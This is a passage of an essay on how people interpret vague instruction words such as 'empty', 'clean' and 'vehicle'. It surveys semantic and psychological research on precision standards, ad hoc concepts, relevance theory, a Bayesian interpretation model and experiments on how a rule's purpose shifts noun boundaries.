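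Lasersohn (1999) instead argues in *Pragmatic Halos* that "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false if she arrived fifteen seconds after three, but close enough to the truth for most purposes. Objecting to the fifteen-second difference would be unreasonable, even though the objection would be correct.

Lasersohn represents this tolerance by a *pragmatic halo*, which is a set of meanings surrounding the strict one. Each differs from the strict meaning only in ways that people can ignore on that occasion, and some are closer to it than others. By default, the halo of a phrase comes from combining the halos of its parts in every possible way. For the order about the tank, these might be:

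- "empty": {no fuel, at most a film, at most a litre}
- "the tank": {the tank with its pipes, the tank alone}

That gives 3 × 2 = 6 versions of the order. The strictest is to leave no fuel in the tank or its pipes. Words such as "exactly", "all" and "perfectly", which Lasersohn calls slack regulators, rule out some of the looser versions. On this view, adding "completely" to "Empty the tank" would do the same without changing the order's strict meaning.

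Lasersohn's evidence for a strict core includes the sentence "Although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake", which sounds contradictory. "The tank is empty, although there is some fuel in it" also sounds contradictory, but Lewis can explain that too, since mentioning the fuel raises the standard. There is also evidence against a strict core. Most speakers Kennedy and McNally consulted saw no contradiction in calling a petrol tank full and adding that one could still top it up.

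Kennedy and McNally nevertheless give absolute adjectives a strict meaning. They suggest that people prefer interpretations that depend less on context, and people can use an endpoint as a standard without a comparison class. They offer two explanations for loose uses. One is Lasersohn's halo, and the other is that scales can have a coarser or finer grain, like rulers marked in half inches or in sixteenths. A film of fuel in a tank does not move the needle on a dashboard gauge, so on a scale as coarse as the gauge's, the tank is at the endpoint and counts as empty.

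Lewis, Lasersohn, and Kennedy and McNally write mainly about statements. Boisvert and Ludwig hold that an order is obeyed only when its declarative core comes true. If that is right, the first three accounts have the following consequences for the drained tank.

| Account | Did the worker literally empty the tank? |
|---|---|
| Unger | No, and hardly anyone ever could |
| Lewis | Yes, if a film did not matter under the standard in force |
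| Lasersohn | No, but the result may be close enough |
| Kennedy and McNally, with halos | No, but the result may be close enough |
| Kennedy and McNally, with coarse scales | Yes, if the scale ignores a film |

This need not change what the worker should do. If the person who gave the order meant to tolerate a film, the worker has met the compliance conditions even where the table has "No". On Lasersohn's account, someone who insists on the last drop is being unreasonable but is right about what the words mean, while on Lewis's account that person has changed the standard.

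Giving "empty" a second conventional sense that allows for leftovers would only postpone the dispute, because the list of senses would again keep growing. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* points out that the same method would require a sense of "nine o'clock" covering 8.55 to 9.05, and presumably others for longer and shorter intervals.

### The lecture from five to six

Wilson has a different complaint, about how anyone knows what the standard of precision is. Suppose a notice lists a lecture from 5.00 to 6.00. A student with several lectures to get to that day will accept the notice if this one starts slightly late and ends slightly early, but not if it starts early and runs over.

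The size of the error cannot explain the difference. Lectures from 5.03 to 5.57 and from 4.57 to 6.03 are both off by three minutes at each end, so any rule that allows a certain number of minutes either way allows both or neither. One could write a lopsided rule, with a start between 5.00 and 5.05 and an end between 5.55 and 6.00, but only after working out that the student wants to hear the whole lecture and get to the next one. A sound engineer preparing to broadcast it live would need another rule. Wilson concludes that "contextually-determined standards of precision" is little more than a placeholder for an explanation.

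Instructions are often lopsided in the same way. A driver told to put 500 litres into a tank that holds 500 can probably stop at 495, but the tank will overflow if the driver puts in 505.

Lasersohn saw that whether people can ignore an error depends on more than its size. Raiders waiting to attack a town at night can treat the townspeople as asleep if a few insomniacs are pottering about at home, but not if the same number are on guard. A halo can therefore include one deviation and exclude another of the same size. Lasersohn gives only a vague sketch, based on Grice's maxims, of what determines which differences people can ignore. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* makes a similar criticism, that Lasersohn brought loose talk to the attention of semanticists without discussing its pragmatics.

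The objection is less serious for Lewis's answer to Unger, which requires only that standards can change. But it is a serious problem for the worker with the tank, because "meet the standard in force" does not help someone who does not know what the standard is.

### Asking for "the full one"

In *Meaning and Context in Children's Understanding of Gradable Adjectives*, Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2009) studied how people respond to requests, looking for evidence on whether absolute adjectives have a strict core. Intuitions about contradictory sentences do not settle the question, since both sides can explain them.

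The researchers told thirty children, ten each aged three, four and five, that a puppet was learning to ask for things. The children saw two objects at a time and had to hand over what the puppet requested, or explain why they could not. Twenty-four university students did the same task with an adult in place of the puppet. Every request had the form "Please give me the full one", which is appropriate only if exactly one object fits. A training round included two faulty requests so that participants would feel free to refuse.

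The table gives the percentage who handed over the object with more of the property.

| Request and objects | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the big one", two small blocks | 90 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
| "the long one", two short rods | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| "the spotted one", both disks spotted | 20 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| "the full one", neither jar full | 60 | 70 | 70 | 12 |

Nearly everyone adjusted "big" and "long" to fit the pair in front of them. Most refused to adjust "spotted", which requires only a minimum of spots, and one child protested, "They're ALL spotted!" These refusals also show that the children were not simply hearing "the full one" as 'the fuller one', since they would then have heard "the spotted one" as 'the more spotted one'.

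Children and adults responded differently to "full". Yet many of the children who complied did not think the jar was full. Eighteen of the children had sorted the same containers in another study within about three weeks of this one. None of them had called the fuller jar full when sorting, but eleven handed it over in this study.

The jars the children had already seen strongly affected their choices. All fifteen children who saw the two part-filled jars before a full one gave the puppet the fuller jar, compared with five of the fifteen who had seen a full jar first. A second experiment, with 17 children and ten adults, showed that an earlier request for "the long one" had not caused this. Three of the ten adults also handed over the fuller jar, and later said, without prompting, that they had made a mistake. In a third experiment, which used wires instead of jars, 70 per cent of three-year-olds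 accepted a partly curled wire as "the straight one", compared with 20 per cent of five-year-olds.

In the video recordings, children who handed over a jar that was not full took about 1.2 seconds between looking at it and touching it, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for a full jar or the bigger of two blocks. If the standard for "full" shifted with context, as it does for "big", they should have been just as quick with the jar that was not full. Syrett and colleagues conclude that the children knew neither jar was full and needed extra time to decide whether one was close enough.

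This is good evidence against treating "full" and "big" alike, but it is limited. The timings for the part-filled jars come from 21 children, and those for the bent wires from only seven. Syrett and colleagues expected that adults would also accept a nearly full jar and take longer to do so, but these experiments did not test that. The training may also have made the adults stricter than they would be in a kitchen, where someone who asks for the full jar usually doesn't care exactly how full it is.

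Later experiments found that "tall" cannot be adjusted to fit every pair of objects either. People refused to pick out the taller of two objects as "the tall one" when both were very short, though they varied in how short was too short. The experimenters proposed a single scheme for both kinds of adjective, in which the standard can move only between a lower and an upper threshold. This scheme could still accommodate the children's delay over the jars, but it would make the difference between "full" and "tall" one of degree.

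### Whorf's petrol drums

Benjamin Lee Whorf, a linguist who worked as a fire-prevention engineer for an insurance company, described how a loose use of "empty" could kill someone. In "The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language", written in 1939, he observed that people are careful around full petrol drums but smoke and drop cigarette ends around "empty" ones, which may be more dangerous because they contain explosive vapour.

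Whorf argued that "empty" has two uses. People apply it to a container that no longer holds its usual contents, even if vapour or residue remains, and also use it to mean something like 'null' or 'inert'. They call the drum empty in the first sense and then behave as if it were empty in the second. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that petrol vapour is invisible, so the smokers may have misjudged the drums because of what they saw rather than because of their language. Whorf's anecdote isn't enough to settle which explanation is right. They may both be partly right, since a warehouse worker who cannot see vapour has more reason to rely on what people call the drum.

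The drum is a difficult case for any view that treats looseness as just a matter of quantity. Petrol vapour can ignite when it makes up roughly 1.4 per cent of the air. In a 200-litre drum, that is about 2.8 litres of vapour, which around a tablespoon of liquid petrol can produce. A drum with that much liquid left in it is more than 99.99 per cent empty, and would count as empty by almost any standard of precision. But as with Lasersohn's guards, whether the drum can be called "empty" depends on what the remainder can do.

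Whether "empty" is an accurate description also depends on what the drum will be used for. It is good enough for a driver collecting drums to be refilled, because the vapour inside doesn't matter. A welder about to cut the same drum open needs a much stricter standard. Lewis's standards apply within a conversation, but people may still rely on a label after that conversation has ended. If the driver labels the drums "empty" and a manager then tells the welder to cut up the empty drums, the welder has to find out what the driver ignored when labelling them.

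## How a hearer works out the intended meaning

People who receive an order can ask what a word in it means, but most do not. When told to "empty the fridge", they seem to know by the time they open the door that the milk has to go and the mustard can stay. Relevance theorists, who explain communication by what makes an utterance worth a hearer's attention, say that such hearers build an ad hoc concept, a meaning for the word that fits the occasion. The theorists took this idea from experiments on how people group things for a purpose.

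### Categories for a purpose

To empty a fridge before a holiday, the assistant has to pick out the food that will not last two weeks. Half a lettuce, an open carton of milk and some cooked rice belong together for this purpose, though they have little else in common. In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983) studied groupings that people create to reach a goal, such as things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Birds resemble one another because feathers, wings and nests tend to go together, but a dog and a stereo have no such set of shared features and form a category only for someone escaping a fire.

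Psychologists already knew that ordinary categories are graded. People find a chair a better example of furniture than a bookcase, for instance. Barsalou tested whether ad hoc categories are graded too, or whether all their members count equally. Twelve students read short stories about people with a goal. In one, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia and has to get out of Las Vegas. The students were given six things Roy might do, circled the ones that were ways to escape being killed, and ranked all six from best example to worst. They did the same for seven other categories.

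The students' rankings agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The students agreed less about where some categories ended. Four of the sets included doubtful cases, such as moving to Reno, which is in the same state as Las Vegas. Agreement about what belonged averaged 0.79 in those sets and 0.97 in the others, and for five of the eight doubtful items it was only 0.17. Yet the students ranked the items just as consistently in those four sets as in the others. Similarly, two people clearing a fridge could agree that the milk is more urgent than the yoghurt, and the yoghurt more urgent than the mustard, but disagree about whether to throw out the yoghurt.

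In another experiment, students agreed about as much on which members were typical of ad hoc categories as of ordinary ones such as fruit and birds. But ad hoc categories were harder to find in memory. Barsalou showed 36 students 48 words in groups of four, and later asked them to recall as many as they could.

| Groups of words | Words recalled | Groups with at least one word recalled (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
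| Ordinary categories | 58% | 9.4 |
| Ad hoc categories | 42% | 7.3 |
| Unrelated words | 33% | 7.3 |

The students reached no more of the ad hoc groups than of the random ones. But once they reached a group, they recalled more of its words if it was an ad hoc category, so the category helped somewhat.

The last experiment bears most directly on instructions. Twenty-four students tried to say what sets of four items had in common. One set was getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school. Half the students first read a story for each set. The story for this one was about a man who had moved to the west coast and had no friends there. Students who read the stories rated the ad hoc categories 6.33 on average for ease, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.29 for those who had no stories. The stories made no significant difference for ordinary categories,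 which everyone found easy. An assistant who does not know about the holiday is like a student without the story, and sees only lettuce, milk and rice.

The samples were small, and Barsalou claimed only that some ad hoc categories work like this. The article is also about categories that people describe in phrases, not single words, but it suggests how people could adjust a word's meaning. They can take a familiar concept and add or delete properties, as when a dieter orders a salad without dressing. To find restaurants with a view of the sunset, they can go through the ones they know and check each for large windows facing west. The best members of such a category are the ones that matter most to the goal, and they need not resemble the other members. Foods are judged by their calories when the category is things not to eat on a diet, and would be judged by how soon they spoil when it is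 things to take out of the fridge.

### How stable are ordinary concepts?

In a chapter published in 1987, Barsalou argued that ordinary concepts are unstable too. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports Barsalou's finding that, across twenty groups, the average correlation between two people's ratings of how typical things were ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. According to a blogger's summary of the chapter, *Barsalou* (2012), people's own ratings also changed over time, with a correlation between the first and second ratings of 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more. American students judged robins and sparrows to be typical birds from an American point of view, but swans and peacocks when they tried to take a Chinese one. Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory", which people assemble to suit the situation.

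An order to sell the furniture covers an odd-looking chair as much as an ordinary one, because an atypical member of a category is still a member. Glucksberg and another psychologist, Michael McCloskey, tested membership directly in *Natural categories* (1978). In each of two sessions, thirty students judged 540 pairs, deciding whether the item belonged to the category, such as an apple to fruit. They were consistent about clear members, such as chairs as furniture, and clear non-members, such as cucumbers. They disagreed with one another about intermediate cases, such as bookends as furniture, and often changed their own answers between sessions. So the instability can affect what an order covers, but mainly in intermediate cases.

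Scott doubts that the concepts themselves change. Each person's repeated ratings differed mostly for moderately typical items, where a seven-point scale leaves plenty of room for variation. People were more consistent when they ranked the items instead of rating them. Ratings also vary with context. The psychologists Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben had found that people rate coffee and tea as more typical beverages after reading about two secretaries who have a drink during their morning break. Scott suggests that these readers keep their original concept of a beverage and form a second concept, of a beverage that secretaries drink in the morning.

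To test whether the ratings were stable, Scott asked 31 students to rate 200 pairs of a category and an item, one at a time and in random order. In earlier studies people had rated whole lists, which might have given them hints about what the category was meant to include. Without the lists, the average ratings still correlated at 0.90 or more with those of 32 students who had rated whole lists. Their correlations with ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975 ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

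That is a strong result for averages, but an order usually passes between two people. In Scott's one-at-a-time group, the average correlation between two individuals ranged from 0.22 for monsters to 0.70 for clothing. The experiment also removed a hint without giving anyone a new purpose, whereas the fridge order has a different purpose on each day.

Relevance theorists need only an encoded concept that is stable enough to start from and an ability to build another from it, so concepts need not be as unstable as Barsalou claimed. Scott accepts both requirements in explaining the coffee ratings. Wilson takes a similar view when using Barsalou's work. Hearers know a lot about birds or fridges, different parts of that knowledge come to mind on different occasions, and they build the concept they need from those parts. Wilson adds that Barsalou gave no definite account of what starts this process,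 which direction it takes or when it ends.

Barsalou (2026), in *Ad Hoc Categories*, has since objected to the way others use the term. He reserves "ad hoc category" for groupings that serve a goal and cut across natural resemblances, and says that researchers should not lump these together with the variability of all concepts. The relevance theorists' term includes cases of both. "Bird" in a sentence about Christmas dinner is an ordinary concept that varies with the situation. Working out what "empty" means before a holiday also requires a goal-based category in the original sense, the things that will not keep.

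### The relevance-theoretic procedure

In relevance theory, an utterance is relevant to a hearer to the extent that it has worthwhile effects for little effort. The effects are mostly conclusions that are true and that the hearer can draw by combining the utterance with what they already know. The effort goes into remembering, perceiving and inferring. Hearers can assume that an utterance is worth their attention, and that it is as relevant as the speaker's abilities and preferences allow.

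Relevance theorists derive from this a procedure in which hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and accept the first one that meets their expectations of relevance (Carston, 2010, *Lexical pragmatics, ad hoc concepts and metaphor*). Carston compares this procedure with other quick rules of thumb that use a little of the available information and do not compare every possible answer.

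Suppose the owner of the fridge has been talking about tomorrow's flight and then says, "Empty the fridge." The assistant's reasoning might go like this:

1. *Encoded concept.* The word "empty" brings to mind the concept 'with nothing inside', which is only a clue to what the owner means.
2. *Background knowledge.* The talk of the flight has made some facts easy to recall: the owner will be away for two weeks, milk goes sour, mustard keeps for months, and a rotten lettuce smells.
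3. *Expected conclusions.* The assistant expects the order to have some point for a person about to leave. Likely conclusions are that nothing should rot while the owner is away and that the kitchen should not smell on their return.
4. *Adjustment.* The assistant looks for a meaning of "empty" that would support those conclusions, and arrives at an ad hoc concept, EMPTY*, roughly 'with nothing inside that will spoil within two weeks'. (Relevance theorists use the asterisk to mark ad hoc concepts.)
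5. *Stopping point.* This interpretation gives the order enough of a point, so the assistant stops there and does not wonder whether the owner also has something against mustard.

Wilson holds that hearers adjust the meaning, the background assumptions and the conclusions in parallel, not in the numbered order, and often reason backwards from a conclusion they expect to the meaning that would justify it. On the day of the move, what comes to mind is lifting and tipping, so a loose jar matters and the assistant would stop at something close to the encoded meaning.

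Carston uses the proposal "Let's dance" to show how much the intended meaning can vary between situations. A partner who understood only the encoded concept would know too little to join in. At a ball, the proposal may mean a waltz, and at a Scottish ceilidh, a round for six people. If a couple are already shuffling about without much energy when the music changes, it may mean dancing with some life. If they are walking happily down a busy street, it probably means walking close together, in step and more lightly. This last use includes movements that are not strictly dancing and may exclude elaborate dancing that takes years of training.

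### A probabilistic account

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman take a different approach in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation* (2017). They treat interpretation as reasoning about why a speaker chose a particular word. When someone calls a person tall, the hearer may know neither the person's height, *x*, nor the height above which the speaker counts people as tall, *θ*. The hearer estimates both together:

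H(x, θ | u) ∝ S(u | x, θ) × P(x) × P(θ)

H is the probability the hearer gives to a height and a threshold after hearing the utterance *u*, and ∝ means 'is proportional to'. P(x) is the probability of each height beforehand. P(θ) is the probability of each threshold beforehand, which Lassiter and Goodman take to be the same for all thresholds. S is the probability that a speaker would say *u* if the height and threshold were those:

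S(u | x, θ) ∝ exp(α[ln L(x | u, θ) − C(u)])

Here L is the probability that a literal hearer who already knew the threshold would assign to the true height on hearing *u*. C(u) is the effort of saying *u*, and α is how strongly the speaker prefers the best utterance. Speakers therefore tend to choose an utterance that makes the true height easy to guess and takes little effort to say.

A high threshold makes "tall" more informative. If one person in ten is above the threshold, a literal hearer who learns that someone is tall will consider each height above it ten times as probable as before; if half of people are above it, only twice as probable. But fewer people are above a high threshold, so the speaker is less likely to be talking about one of them. The most probable thresholds are therefore well above average height, but not so high that hardly anyone is tall. With words like "empty"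 and "full", many of the things people talk about may be at the end of the scale. A strict threshold is then both informative and often met, so hearers will favour it. This gives a reason for the endpoint standard without making it part of the encoded meaning.

In an order, what the hearer needs to estimate is what the speaker wants. If there are just a few candidate meanings, *m*, the same reasoning reduces to Bayes' rule:

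P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

Suppose someone hands a helper a jar and says, "Make sure this is clean." The speaker may want it rinsed, washed or sterilised. Before the speaker says anything, washing is the most likely wish in a kitchen and sterilising in a laboratory. "Clean" is the natural word for 'washed', but a speaker who wants the jar rinsed or sterilised will often say so. The numbers below are invented. The second column gives the chance that the speaker would choose "clean" given each wish, so its numbers need not add up to 1.

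| Meaning | Chance of saying "clean" | Kitchen, before | Kitchen, after | Laboratory, before | Laboratory, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinsed | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Washed | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Sterilised | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

For the kitchen, the three products are 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. They total 0.725, so the probability of 'washed' is 0.63 / 0.725, or about 0.87. For the laboratory, the products are 0.015, 0.225 and 0.28, which total 0.52. The probability of 'washed' is then 0.225 / 0.52, or about 0.43, and that of 'sterilised' is 0.28 / 0.52, or about 0.54.

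A helper who acts on the more likely meaning will be wrong 13 per cent of the time in the kitchen and 46 per cent of the time in the laboratory. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of 0.2, the helper should ask in the laboratory but can wash the jar without asking in the kitchen. If there is nobody to ask in the laboratory, sterilising the jar is the better choice, unless it is made of a plastic that melts. Sterilising normally includes washing, so it will also satisfy a speaker who only wanted the jar washed.

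The laboratory result depends heavily on the chance that someone there says "clean" when they mean 'sterilised'. If that chance were 0.2 instead of 0.4, 'washed' would be more probable, by about 0.59 to 0.37. The two meanings are equally probable at about 0.32. In a laboratory where everyone says "sterile" when they mean 'sterilised', "clean" is therefore some evidence that washing is enough. In the kitchen, 0.05 is far too low a probability for 'sterilised' if a pan of jam is boiling on the stove.

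### Prediction or hindsight?

A theory of interpretation should predict what a hearer will understand before anyone sees what they do, but relevance theory may not be able to. Suppose the assistant empties the fridge completely before the holiday, switches it off and leaves the door open. This reading of "empty" takes more effort to reach than the loose one, on which the mustard can stay, but it supports more conclusions, such as that the owner will save two weeks' electricity. The theory has no common unit for effects and effort, so it does not settle whether the extra conclusions are worth the extra effort. A relevance theorist can therefore explain either result afterwards, by saying that the loose reading met the assistant's expectations if the mustard stays, or that those expectations were higher if it goes.

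"Expectations of relevance" explains more than Levinson's I-principle because relevance theory defines relevance, but it similarly leaves unclear when a hearer stops interpreting. It still allows some predictions. If the owner has just said that the freezer needs defrosting, the assistant should be more likely to read "empty" strictly, and an experimenter could test this by changing only the earlier remark. Many theories would predict the same result, so confirming it would give little support to relevance theory in particular.

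A better test would measure effort independently. Carston points to recordings of electrical activity in the brain, which may help because two tasks can take the same time even when one requires more work from the brain. These recordings could show which of two readings takes more effort, but not how much relevance a hearer expects.

The probabilistic account can be just as flexible in hindsight. If the laboratory helper washes the jar and stops, one can lower a probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and claim that the account predicted the result. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the probabilities independently. They could ask one group of laboratory workers how often they want glassware sterilised, ask a second group what they would say when they wanted this, and then test how a third group interprets "clean". Relevance theorists could similarly measure which facts come to mind most easily,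 which would improve their theory.

With such measurements, the accounts could make different predictions about when people ask questions. A hearer who accepts the first satisfactory interpretation does not find out how close the second one was. After an hour of washing beakers, a helper may think of 'washed' first, accept it and never consider sterilising. A hearer who weighs all the meanings will notice that two are almost equally likely in the laboratory case, and so has a reason to ask. Relevance theorists could answer that an alert helper expects more of an utterance in a laboratory, and so would not be satisfied so soon. But something has to make the helper alert, and the near tie is the obvious candidate. Perhaps people usually take the first good interpretation and weigh alternatives only when the stakes are high or something seems off. In that case, the probabilities would describe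 the problem hearers face, and the relevance procedure would be a shortcut that usually solves it.

### What kind of thing is EMPTY*?

Relevance theorists also disagree about what the hearer has built. According to Carston, encoded and ad hoc concepts are both atoms, meaning that they have no parts. A concept is something like an address in memory. Its content is just the set of things it applies to, and what a person knows about those things is stored at the address but isn't part of the concept. One argument for this view is that hardly any words have adequate definitions, despite centuries of attempts. The definition of 'red', for example, would presumably be 'colour' plus some other feature, but nobody can describe that feature without using the word 'red'.

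One objection is that a hearer can turn 'with nothing inside' into 'with nothing inside that will spoil' by adding a condition, but an atomic concept has no parts to which a condition could be added. *Redefining Lexical Semantics and Pragmatics* lists many writers who have noticed this conflict, among them Nicholas Allott and Mark Textor. The chapter itself treats a concept's content as the knowledge that atomists say is stored alongside it, which makes an ad hoc concept more like a bundle of information. This is closer to Barsalou's account, in which people add and delete properties.

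Carston replies that hearers adjust a meaning using their general knowledge of the world, without needing to take the encoded concept apart. One atomic concept can still be narrower than another, because it can apply to fewer things. *Redefining Lexical Semantics and Pragmatics* accepts that this is coherent but raises an objection from Alison Hall. If concepts are atomic, the knowledge stored with them cannot determine what they apply to, yet Carston's account relies on that knowledge to lead the hearer to the right set of things.

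EMPTY* applies to a fridge that contains mustard but not to one that contains milk, because milk spoils. It is hard to see how the assistant could have the concept without having that reason. Suppose the assistant finds a jar of home-made kimchi. If it knows that fermented cabbage keeps for months, it can work out that the kimchi does not stop the fridge from being EMPTY*, because EMPTY* concerns spoiling. An atomist can explain this too, by putting 'concerns spoiling' in the file instead of the concept, so the assistant's behaviour will not decide the dispute. But the bundle view explains more simply how the assistant can apply the concept to something new.

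Carston concedes that some of the new concepts hearers build are not yet full concepts. In one example, a colleague says that an academic has taken ideas from several theories and "stewed them together". The hearer has never met this use of "stew", but understands that the academic's paper is an unoriginal mess. That is enough for the conversation, even if the hearer would hesitate to use the verb that way. People can probably follow some orders with a similarly partial understanding. A new kitchen hand whose chef says to "wake up" a sauce may correctly add lemon without being able to say what else would count as waking it up.

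### Building a meaning or remembering one

Many meanings that look ad hoc may be ones the hearer already has. Carston points out that English has a handful of words for tiredness, such as "weary", "sleepy" and "exhausted", but people can probably think about many more kinds of tiredness. A hearer who takes "tired" to mean 'too tired to go out' may be finding a familiar concept that has no word. *Redefining Lexical Semantics and Pragmatics* remarks that it is then unclear in what sense the concept is ad hoc.

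Repetition can also make an ad hoc category familiar. Barsalou describes an experiment with Brian Ross in which people saw lists of words and then had to estimate, without warning, how many had come from each category. They could not do this for ad hoc categories at first. After working with the categories repeatedly for a week, they did it as well as for ordinary ones. Some goal-based categories even get their own words. Barsalou's example is "food", which groups certain plants, animals and manufactured things only because people eat them.

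Carston's later work gives stored senses a larger role. In their 2015 survey of research on polysemy, Ingrid Falkum and Agustín Vicente treat it as an open question which senses people store and which they work out each time. The answer may differ between hearers. A new assistant asked to "empty the fridge" before a family's holiday has to work out what that means, but one who has done it for the same family every summer can remember.

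Response times can help show whether a hearer is selecting one of a word's existing meanings or constructing a new one. People recognise a word faster when they have just heard something that brings a related idea to mind, an effect psychologists call priming. By testing different related words, an experimenter can find out which parts of a concept are active and which have faded. Paula Rubio-Fernández used priming to compare hearers who select an existing meaning with hearers who construct one by narrowing a concept or understanding a metaphor. Carston reports that information became active and faded in significantly different ways in the two cases, which suggests that constructing a meaning is a different process from selecting one. She calls the results initial encouragement for relevance theory and says that more detailed tests are needed. The results do not show how often hearers construct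 meanings outside the laboratory, and some philosophers deny that words encode concepts from which hearers could construct new meanings.

A stored meaning saves effort, but it can be wrong for a new household. An assistant who has emptied fridges for ten other families before their holidays may automatically throw out the owner's sourdough starter, mistaking the jar of grey, sour-smelling paste for spoiled food.

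## How a rule's purpose moves the boundary of a noun

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, Hart wrote, but "what about bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles?" He held that a word like "vehicle" has a core of settled cases, which a judge can decide from the wording alone, surrounded by doubtful ones. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the example of residents who want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but Fuller thought that the rule obviously did not keep out the memorial, and that nobody could see this without considering the rule's purpose.

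"Vehicle" is an artifact noun, a noun for things made or used for a purpose. Unlike "empty", it has no single scale. Wheels, an engine and the ability to carry people all affect whether something counts as a vehicle, and the rule's author may care about only one of them. A park keeper worried about exhaust fumes has no reason to stop a bicycle, but one worried about toddlers' safety might.

In 1973, the linguist William Labov showed that imagining a use for an object can change which noun people apply to it. *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation* (Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how he asked people to name objects that had handles and varied in width. Without context, people called only the fairly wide ones bowls. When they imagined the same objects full of mashed potato, they called narrower ones bowls more often. Someone who says "wash the bowls"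 after dinner may therefore mean a dish they would have called a cup at breakfast.

Unlike Labov's participants, who named objects, a person following a rule starts with a word and has to decide which objects it covers. Waldon and colleagues tested whether the rule's purpose affects that decision.

### Twelve rules and 144 objects

The researchers recruited 200 people online, all native English speakers in the United States, and analysed the answers of 188. Each participant read twelve rules, seven of them prohibitions and five requirements. Every rule contained an artifact noun and came with pictures of twelve objects. Participants selected every object that would violate each prohibition or satisfy each requirement.

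Each participant read four of the rules with no explanation. Above each of the other eight was one of three possible purposes. These are some of the rules:

| Rule | Possible purposes |
|---|---|
| No vehicles in the town square | Less air pollution; less noise; safety of pedestrians |
| Festival visitors must wear a face covering | Costume; protection from airborne illness; protection from frostbite |
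| Guests must wear shoes in the hotel courtyard | Protection from sharp stones; protection from snakes; a dress code |
| The restaurant may not sell sandwiches | No competition with a Mexican restaurant, a bagel shop or a hot dog stand |

The rule's purpose could affect what counts as a sandwich. A burrito is a doubtful case, but it is the first thing a landlord would worry about if the neighbour were a Mexican restaurant.

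Two other groups rated the pictured objects without being given a rule. One group of 40 people rated to what extent each object belonged to the category, for example to what extent a flashlight is an electronic device. Another group of 120 rated features relevant to the rules' purposes, such as to what extent the object gives off light. The researchers could then compare these ratings with what people selected under a rule.

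Waldon and colleagues report in detail on four objects for the rule "No electronic devices are allowed in the theater." Its possible purposes were to prevent distracting noise, distracting light and pirate recordings.

| Object | Is it an electronic device? | Effect of the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flashlight | Doubtful | People selected it most often when the purpose was to limit light |
| Boombox | Clearly yes | People selected it most often when the purpose was to limit noise or there was no stated purpose, and less often when it was to limit light |
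| Tablet | Clearly yes | Very little |
| Candle | Clearly no | None; people hardly ever selected it |

Participants' answers about the candle show that they were not simply enforcing the rule's purpose. A lit candle gives off distracting light, and a theatre manager would surely object to one, but participants did not think it broke a rule about electronic devices. Their answers about the boombox are harder to reconcile with Hart's view. A boombox clearly belongs to the core of "electronic device", yet participants were less inclined to apply the rule to it when the managers were worried only about light.

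### How many objects moved

For most objects, the purpose made little difference. Waldon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each object's selection rate across the four conditions (the three purposes and no purpose), and it was below 0.1 for about 72 per cent of the objects. Category ratings also predicted selection well. On the whole, people selected the things that others, who knew of no rule, had called electronic devices, vehicles or shoes.

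The 72 per cent partly reflects which pictures the researchers chose. By the category ratings, 51 per cent of the objects were clear members, 32 per cent were clear non-members and only 17 per cent were edge cases. Purpose had its largest effects among the edge cases, so a set with more flashlights and fewer tablets would have shown more movement. The cut-off of 0.1 also allows fairly large differences between conditions. If half the participants selected an object in three conditions and 69 per cent selected it in the fourth, the object's standard deviation would still be under 0.1.

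There were too few edge cases to account for the other 28 per cent of objects, so at least 11 per cent of all objects, or about 16 of the 144, must have been clear members or clear non-members that moved. Some of this movement may be chance, because only about 42 people saw each rule with any one purpose. For an object that half of them selected, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07. But chance has a smaller effect on objects that nearly everyone selects, so it is a poor explanation for large movements among clear members.

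### A weighted sum and a threshold

Waldon and colleagues explain the results with a formula that builds on work by the linguists Galit Sassoon and Julie Fadlon. An object *x* gets a score for a noun:

score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Each *f* measures the object on one dimension, such as how much light it gives off, and each *w* is the weight of that dimension. The noun applies to *x* if the score reaches a threshold, *s*. Because the formula adds the dimensions, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Sassoon and Fadlon think that for natural-kind nouns, such as "duck", the dimensions are multiplied instead, so a very low value on any one counts heavily against the object.

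Changing only the threshold in this formula does not seem to explain how context affected people's choices, although Kennedy and McNally explain the effect of context on "tall" that way. Lowering a threshold can only let more objects in, and raising it can only keep more out. When people learned that the managers were worried about light, they selected the flashlight more often, which requires a lower threshold, and the boombox less often, which requires a higher one. Greater disagreement about the threshold does not fit the results well either. If the purpose had led some people to set it low enough for the flashlight and others to set it too high for the boombox, people should also have selected the tablet less often, but its selection rate hardly changed.

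A second argument comes from comparisons. "This tree is taller than that one" needs no threshold because it only compares two heights, and its truth does not depend on the purpose of the conversation. To understand "This place is more a church than that one", the hearer still has to know whether the speaker means the architecture, the services or the legal status. Waldon and colleagues conclude that context can affect which dimensions count and how much weight each one gets, as well as where the threshold lies.

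To fit the formula to their data, they reduced it to two dimensions wherever a rule had a stated purpose. One was the object's category rating, and the other was its rating on the feature relevant to the purpose:

score(x) = γ × category(x) + (1 − γ) × feature(x)

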